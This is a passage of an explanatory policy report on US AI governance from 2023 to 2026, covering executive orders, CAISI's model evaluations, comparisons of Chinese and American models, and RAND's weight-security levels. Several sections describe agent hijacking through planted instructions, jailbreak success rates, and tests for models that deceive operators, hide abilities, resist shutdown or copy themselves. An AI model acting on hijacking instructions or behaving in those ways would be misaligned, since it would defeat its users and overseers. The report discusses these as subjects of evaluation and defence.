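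That older mandate formally remained in force for another year, until Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum in June 2026 by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The replacement does not mention the Commerce Department. It directs the defense and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It also tells them to form security partnerships with "willing" companies, for example to prevent distillation or vet staff. The new memorandum therefore keeps control as a standard for the government's own AI systems, but it has no matching provision for testing the models that companies sell to everyone else.

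On May 29, 2026, NIST announced that it had also dropped "safety" from the name of the Institute's consortium of outside partners. The AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organizations, is now the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as part of a continuing shift under Trump. The consortium now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promotes American AI.

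Its actual program has changed less. NIST restarted a task group on chemical and biological security, and another group will work with the intelligence community's research agency on problems that include misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to attack. The work on misinformation is a little surprising, since the Action Plan had directed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI risk guidance. Loss of control is not the stated subject of any of the six task groups.

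### The Action Plan of July 2025

Trump ordered the plan three days after he revoked Biden's order. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the plan is a 23-page document by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI czar David Sacks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was then also acting as national security adviser. Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, compares the AI race to the space race.

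The 2025 Action Plan consists of "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies, so it can't bind a company by itself. But the verbs in those recommendations show how much the agencies were meant to demand of anyone.

| Subject | Main verbs | Agencies named | Who would have a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of frontier models | "Evaluate", in partnership with developers | CAISI, with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks | No company |
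| Interpretability and control research | "Launch" a program, "prioritize" advances | The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | No company |
| Protection of AI companies from theft | "Collaborate" with developers | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies | No company |
| Incident response | "Partner" with industry, "modify" federal playbooks, "encourage" sharing of vulnerabilities | NIST and CAISI; Defense, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence | Federal security officers, who would have to consult AI officials |
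| Biosecurity | "Require" screening, "create enforcement mechanisms", "convene" industry | None for the requirement; the White House science office for the convening | Research institutions with federal funding |

The plan's passage on testing argues that because American models are ahead, their dangers are probably a "preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Testing for this purpose is useful even if the developer changes nothing afterward, since it tells the government what to expect from China. Perhaps for that reason, the plan does not specify what should happen to an American model that proves dangerous. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) nevertheless lists this passage first among the recommendations that excited the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. The plan comes closest to giving test results legal consequences in a separate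 passage, which suggests that regulators "explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

The plan also makes a military case for research on control and interpretability, which means understanding how a model produces its answers. It says developers often can't explain a particular answer, and treats this as an obstacle to using AI where lives are at stake, as in defense. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same argument, calling the opacity of AI models a serious national security risk. This reframing seems to lose relatively little of the safety aim, since armies and people worried about loss of control both want systems that reliably do what the people in charge intend. But the plan only recommends research, and developers could ignore the findings.

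Biden's Order 14110 required developers to tell the government how they protected their model weights from theft. The Action Plan replaces this requirement with an offer to help companies guard against hackers and insiders. The Trump administration talked more about China than Biden's did, but it dropped the only requirement on weight security, which helps protect the US lead. The plan does call for data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments, but only for military and intelligence work. Companies training models elsewhere can choose their own level of protection.

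The plan's incident-response passage covers AI failures that could disrupt critical services. It would add AI to the procedures that response teams already follow. A separate passage proposes a center led by Homeland Security where critical infrastructure operators could share information about threats. Unlike California's SB 53, neither proposal would require developers to report serious incidents.

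Biosecurity is the exception. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This is stricter than Biden's 2024 framework, which let funded researchers use any supplier that attested to following the screening rules. As a funding condition, the requirement would reach suppliers only through their customers. So the security framing coincided with a stricter rule, on paper, in the one area where the rule fell on someone other than AI developers. However, a year later auditors found no new enforcement mechanism.

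The administration was willing to put conditions on frontier developers when it cared enough about the subject. Under the plan, the government would buy language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective" and free of ideological bias. The plan could have made safety testing a condition of the same contracts but did not. It also says that whether to release a model's weights is "fundamentally up to the developer".

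### The six questions, document by document

| Question | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Security memorandum (October 2024) | CAISI statement (June 2025) | Action Plan (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Developers of models above the training threshold; owners of large clusters | No developer | No developer | No developer; research institutions with federal funding |
| What must they do? | Report on training, weight security and test results | Nothing; they may volunteer models for testing | Nothing; they may sign testing agreements | Institutions must use DNA suppliers that screen orders |
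| Which dangers are covered? | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, threats to civil rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; adversaries' AI | Weapons, cyberattacks, adversaries' AI; control as a research topic |
| Who checks? | Commerce, using companies' own reports | The AI Safety Institute; other agencies for classified tests | CAISI, with help from other agencies | CAISI for models; no named agency for DNA screening |
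| What follows a breach? | No penalty in section 4.2; any penalty would come from the Defense Production Act | Nothing for developers | Nothing for developers | Unspecified enforcement for research institutions |
| How easily can it be withdrawn? | By presidential order, as in January 2025 | By presidential order, as in June 2026 | By decision of the Commerce Secretary | The administration can simply drop a recommendation |

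Order 14110 was the only one of the four documents that placed a duty on AI developers, and the only one that relied on a defense statute. A security argument can therefore support a duty that covers loss of control. The argument didn't protect the duty from repeal, because Congress had never written the duty into law.

The Trump administration narrowed the range of dangers covered by the Institute's testing, which had always been voluntary. As late as October 2024, testing on national-security grounds still included autonomy and civil rights. The narrower list came with Lutnick's statement and the plan, which suggests that the choice of dangers depended more on who was in office than on the use of a security argument.

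Readers can't tell from these texts whether anyone acted on them. Biden gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, but his order doesn't show how many companies filed one or whether the reports were any good. Bullock warned on the day the Action Plan came out that its value would depend on later orders and the work of agencies.

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the status of all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It judged that the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54, while nine were in progress. The public record was insufficient to determine the status of the other 33. Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something. CAISI, for instance, had released several evaluations of AI models, but the audit found no public evidence of how other agencies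 used them in their decisions.

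## Test results: what CAISI measures and what follows from it

The Trump administration repealed Biden's reporting requirement but kept the voluntary testing of AI models and added more companies in 2026. By May of that year, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Officials under both presidents have defended this testing on national security grounds, and it has had more than two years to gain some force, so it is a good case for judging whether the reframing works.

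### What developers have agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the agreements "MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). MOUs usually record intentions without creating enforceable duties.

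The agreements let government testers examine a model before and after its public release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model would do for someone who got around its refusals of dangerous requests.

Participation is voluntary, and Meta, which also builds advanced models, was not among the five companies in May. Companies that take part can still release their models whatever the testers find. NIST describes the purpose as sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no minimum testing period or power to hold a model back.

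Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no reason. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* took the removal as a sign of disagreement inside the government, and noted that several federal officials had publicly questioned early access because foreign spies might target it. So officials can also use security as an argument against testing. This objection is strongest if the government holds its own copy of an unreleased model, and weaker if testers work through the company's servers, as CAISI did with OpenAI and Anthropic models in at least one large evaluation, because the weights then stay on those servers.

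### How an evaluation works

That evaluation covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method in unusual detail.

1. **Getting the model.** CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. To make sure it had set the model up properly, it reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had published.
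2. **Choosing the tests.** CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cyberattack, software engineering, science and mathematics. Anyone can repeat a public benchmark, but its answers may have leaked into a model's training data. CAISI therefore also uses private ones, such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.
3. **Running them.** On the longer tasks the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps within a fixed budget. In the test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), the limit was 300 messages per task.
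4. **Comparing.** The same tests went to three American models and to DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, then switched it back on to measure how well they resist misuse.
5. **Combining the scores.** CAISI turns results from many benchmarks into a single figure for each model.

The last step borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

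p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescales θ so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and should solve the task about 91% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower should solve it about 9% of the time.

Once every model has a score, CAISI can look for the American model that a Chinese model matches and compare their release dates. GLM-5.2 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, which is six months older. In cyber ability, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

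How many months behind China appears to be depends a good deal on the mix of tests used to calculate the overall ability figure, because the gap between models varies from test to test. On GPQA, a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference within the margins of error. On PortBench, which is private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

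### The TRAINS Taskforce

NIST's staff can't judge every danger alone. For example, only people with security clearance can check whether a model's advice about a nuclear device is correct. CAISI finds such people through the Taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. Members regularly give feedback and may join evaluations.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members of November 2024:

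- the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 the Taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST doesn't name the new ones. The Taskforce's stated subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military power.

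### Five reports on Chinese models

CAISI's best-known publications are evaluations of Chinese models. The Action Plan directed it to publish such evaluations, and it released five between September 2025 and July 2026.

| Date | Chinese models | American models compared | Tests | Main result on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks, including security and political content | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
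| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Eight capability benchmarks and one on censorship | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Nine capability benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus hijacking and safeguards | Six months behind overall, four in cyber |
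| July 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | Leading American cyber models | Exploit writing and a simulated network attack | Reached step 17 of 32 in the attack, against 28.5 |

The first report was the most critical on security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives figures for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Under a common jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

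The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese and 7% when they asked in English.

Later results were better for the Chinese companies. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although the American models resisted attacks generated by CAISI's own software for longer. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. The biology test scored whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. As CAISI points out, anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway.

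Kimi K3 was the most worrying of the five for defenders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. However, the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

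The most serious objection to these reports is that CAISI also has the job of promoting American AI, which gives it a stake in the result. Lutnick added to this concern when he introduced the DeepSeek report by announcing that "American AI dominates". The reports themselves are more even-handed. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, and CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released.

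The 2025 cost comparison is out of date. That year NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, based on one American model that was 35% cheaper on average. In May 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with the American model closest to it in cost, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

Some people consider private tests fairer than public ones, while others object that outsiders can't check them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that V4 did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's technical report suggests. One explanation is that V4 was trained on some of the public test questions. Outsiders can't confirm this without the private questions, and publishing those would ruin the test.

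In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran with their developers' added filters, as they do for ordinary customers, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards from their training. The results fairly represent what a business gets if it downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it without adding safeguards. But they are a poor guide to how carefully Z.ai trained the model, or to the safety of Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI didn't test.

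Small differences in setup can also change the scores. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% for exploit writing in its own report and at 24% in the joint report two weeks later. Kimi K3 scored 32%, so it ranks above GLM-5.2 either way, but a gap of two or three points between models means little.

The US lead is the most useful figure for the race argument. A lead of four to eight months supports the premise that China is close, but it also leaves time for some precautions. The hypothetical 30-day test from the start of this discussion would use up an eighth of an eight-month lead only if the company stopped all other work while it waited.

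### What the public learns about American models

CAISI's publications are much gentler on American developers. In late 2024, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, the center published joint reports with its UK counterpart on pre-release models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026, the figures it released on American models came mostly from its reports on Chinese models, which included them for comparison.

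The results for the comparison models can be more alarming than the main findings. In the exploit-writing test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the milestones, well over twice GLM-5.2's share. On this measure the American model was the more dangerous of the two, at least with its outer safeguards off. A report on Mythos Preview might have discussed what Anthropic should do about that, but this was outside the scope of a report on GLM-5.2.

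In June 2026, even this limited openness came into doubt. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause publishing reports on its model reviews while they implemented Order 14409. The order directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to jointly set up a classified testing process.

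On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, called for CAISI to resume publishing its research on frontier AI models. He argued in a letter that published research helps American developers compete and helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd used competition with China as an argument for openness, but he asked for publication only "to the extent possible", and his examples of valuable findings were all about Chinese models.

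The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out the next month, so the pause did not stop evaluations of Chinese models, at least at first. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Some work on methods has continued in public. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry-risk benchmark that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as the first from its partnership with the center. A month later, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the center asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. Neither shows how any American model performed.

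Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because it may have reported flaws privately or in classified form. It is better evidence that Americans who want to know what government testers found have to rely on the British testers, and on developers' willingness to publish the findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. "Entirely" is a little strong, given UK AISI's findings.

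### Which dangers the tests cover

Nearly all the published work is about people misusing models. The capability tests measure how much a model could help an attacker or a scientist, and the safeguard tests measure whether it would comply with such requests. DualChem and the uplift guide extend the same approach. Agent hijacking is closer to loss of control because the agent stops serving its user, but it stops because an outsider has tricked it. A model that resists every such trick might still pursue aims of its own.

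None of the main findings in the five reports on Chinese models concerns that second possibility. Testers could look for it by checking whether a model deceives its operators, hides its abilities during a test or tries to avoid being shut down. UK AISI has published work of this kind, including RepliBench (2025), a set of tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself to other machines and keep running there.

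The gap doesn't come from a lack of expertise. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, and Transformer reports that many people consider the center's technical staff among the best in Washington. Some of them may well study loss of control in unpublished work. But Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" does little to encourage them to prioritize it, and it would be strange to measure a Chinese model's tendency to deceive its operators without reporting the same tendency in American models.

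### Money and leadership

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the year's total to about $15 million. That is less than the $25 million that Astral Codex Ten estimated a single large company would spend on the testing in current bills.

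Estimates of the budget gap with Britain vary because people count the loan differently. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times the center's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both figures imply that the British institute has between $80 million and $90 million a year. It also has more than three times the center's staff.

The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realized he used to work at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason (Quartz, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still held the role that November.

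By then CAISI had been renamed again, to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A change in the center's reporting lines could matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the center could gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Because so little is published, outsiders would find it hard to tell which side was right.

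### Whether a result has ever bound a developer

No CAISI result is publicly known to have required a developer to change a model or delay its release. Companies may have fixed flaws after hearing from the testers, as intended under the agreements, but any such fixes were voluntary.

The most telling evidence comes from June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline and held up GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before, so its results could have guided the decision. Yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic afterward, but the pressure to restore access came from Treasury Secretary Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

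| Question | Answer for CAISI's testing |
|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Nobody; five developers had agreed to take part by May 2026 |
| What must they do? | Give access on agreed terms, with no duty to fix or withhold a model |
| Which dangers are covered? | Mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Who checks? | CAISI, with help from the TRAINS agencies |
| What follows a breach? | No known legal penalty, though the government may be displeased |
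| How easily can it be withdrawn? | The Commerce Secretary can change CAISI's mandate, and a company can stop cooperating |

The security framing probably helped the testing continue under a president who had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy, and the number of participating developers rose from two to five. But the framing did not make test results legal grounds for stopping a release. The bill to write CAISI into law would make the center harder to abolish and give it more money, but developers would still be free to ignore its findings.

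## Security assessments: protecting model weights from theft

Of all safety measures, protecting model weights from theft best fits the argument that safety rules help the United States compete with China. CAISI's testers can report that a model is dangerous, but their reports don't prevent its theft. One theft could erase an American lead and leave a copy of the model without safeguards outside the developer's control. Many safeguards run on the developer's own servers, so a thief wouldn't get them, and further training can remove the rest.

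Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. With weights like these, a thief could run the model for about two-thirds of a cent per thousand words. But weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. They take up terabytes, so moving them is conspicuous, and most employees can use a model without being able to copy its weights. A model's design is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it.

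### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They then defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

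| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what a company must add |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access through restricted software, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
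| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware caps on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes the security measures of the levels below it. To move from SL2 to SL3, a company cuts the number of people who may access the weights and gives the rest software that lets them work with the model without copying it. It also has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, so it monitors sensitive access and hires an elite outside team to act as a disloyal insider would.

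SL4 requires much more. At this level, RAND's researchers don't trust software or general-purpose hardware to provide critical protections, so a company may have to change how it sets up its data centers. It also has to vet its investors and put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

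Caps on outgoing data can stretch the theft of a model's weights from hours to months. Copying 2 terabytes of weights at 100 megabytes a second takes under six hours. Under a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, it takes about 231 days. In competition with China, that delay may be nearly as good as prevention, since CAISI put China's lag at four to eight months and the stolen model would be close to obsolete when it arrived. The delay helps much less against biological weapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen remains dangerous after better models come out.

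RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. A law requiring SL4 would therefore have much less expert agreement behind it than a law requiring SL2. RAND also warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

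### How well developers protect their weights

Developers don't publicly state which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. The speaker can only estimate it, but says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A company that allows this fails SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

The companies' own frameworks give partial answers. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that it calls ASL-3. Anthropic designed these to stop sophisticated criminals, but not attackers with the resources of a state or the most sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so Anthropic promised somewhat less on this point. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious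 help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These targets depend on a model's abilities and don't show how well Google protects its current models.

There is better evidence that SL5 remained out of reach. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach it. The proposal is a clear case of reframing because it begins with AI's place in the American economy, defense and critical infrastructure, and with the foreign hackers who threaten it. Specialists published the first revision of a standard for SL5 data centers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in 2026. If RAND is right about what it takes to stop a determined state, the leading developers have been building models that China could probably steal if it made the theft a top priority.

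The US government may know more than the public, but it has had no general right to the information since Trump revoked the reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 order.

### What thieves and copiers have taken

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had already shared its model with approved researchers, and Mistral had shared its model with an early customer. Neither leak required a foreign intelligence service, and defenses aimed only at Chinese hackers wouldn't have prevented them.

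In the best-known prosecution, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese companies. The best-known intrusion at an AI developer also involved know-how rather than model weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

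Know-how is harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of stealing the methods behind AI progress, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of those methods. A company could reach SL5 for its weights and still lose much of its lead this way.

No Chinese actor obtained the weights of a closed American frontier model in any of these cases, but that is only mildly reassuring. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such attackers stay hidden for years. RAND also cites a statement by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

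Chinese companies may not need the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of large-scale distillation. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, then trained their own models on the answers. Some caution about these figures is warranted because Anthropic wants tighter controls on these competitors and outsiders can't check its account records.

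Weight security does not stop this kind of copying, because the copier never touches the weights. The copier signs up as a customer, asks questions and keeps the answers, which the developer has to provide to stay in business. RAND's SL3 limits queries from any one login, but Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic customer might reach in a few weeks. Identity checks and software that detects many accounts working together are more promising defenses. The government can also bar foreigners from using a model, as it did with one of Anthropic's in June 2026, but the developer then loses its honest foreign customers too.

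Distillation does less damage than weight theft, since the copier gets an imitation and still has to pay to train it, but it weakens the competitive case for weight security. A legislator who wants to slow China has good evidence of distillation and stolen know-how, but only expert warnings about stolen weights. This weakens the safety case less, because that case depends on how bad a theft would be as well as on how often thefts have happened.

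### The export rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to make weight security a legal duty through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the license requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls these the first export controls on model weights.

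BIS argued that theft and diversion were even greater risks for weights than for chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. It also argued, as a safety advocate might, that keeping new models' weights from spreading abroad would leave time to understand each generation's risks and develop "safety mitigations". The rule therefore combined the security and safety arguments for protecting weights in one binding text.

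The rule would have let approved data-center operators store such weights in many foreign countries if they met detailed conditions. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* list, among others:

- compliance with the government's strictest general standard for cloud security, which an accredited outside assessor had to confirm every year
- dedicated devices for the weights, holding no other organization's data
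- monitored limits on how fast data could leave through any route to the weights, with extra restrictions wherever a thief could extract them within six months
- a program against insider threats, and the exclusion of staff who had worked for the Chinese government or military
- no windows in the server rooms, and either round-the-clock patrols or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response

The rule roughly matched RAND's SL3, with parts of SL4. RAND lists the dedicated devices and insider program under SL3 and the cloud standard under SL4. The rule was demanding compared with what Washington has produced since.

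The BIS rule also had large gaps. Its security conditions covered storage abroad, so they did little to protect weights kept in American data centers. Developers could still publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The rule placed no new restrictions on foreigners' use of a model over the internet, so it would not have stopped distillation even if it had taken full effect.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule and until January 2026 to meet its main security conditions. On May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and offended dozens of countries by treating them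 as second-tier. These objections apply much more to the rule's limits on chips than to its control on weights, which was a small part of the rule, so they are weak evidence that anyone in the administration opposed guarding weights as such.

The text stayed in the federal regulations for another 18 months, but nobody enforced it. In November 2026, BIS replaced it with a rule that is stricter toward China in several ways. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This was a considerable change of approach. As the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had maintained since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export.

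BIS could have kept the control on weights at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), BIS kept two parts of the old rule that concerned chips but removed the category for model weights. The administration was evidently willing to impose binding rules in the name of competition with China, but it imposed them on companies that sell chips and rent out computing power, not on the developers of American models.

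### Presidential Memorandum 11

The government's main action on weight security since then is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. That describes the aim fairly, but the agencies can give help only to companies that want it.

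The White House gave the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" developers. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, help vet staff and improve the security of data centers. They may also support research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". RAND had thought companies would need this kind of help to reach SL5, so the offer could be valuable to developers that accept it. The memorandum doesn't require the agencies to disclose publicly which companies accept.

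The memorandum's procurement condition has more force. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, which include protecting the confidentiality of AI systems that the national security agencies use. This condition might apply to a supplier with careless security. However, the policies also protect the government from its own suppliers by forbidding them to keep any power to disable such a system, or to modify it significantly without the government's approval. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model would need permission before making a major change to the government's copy.

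| Question | Export rule (January 2025) | Memorandum 11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
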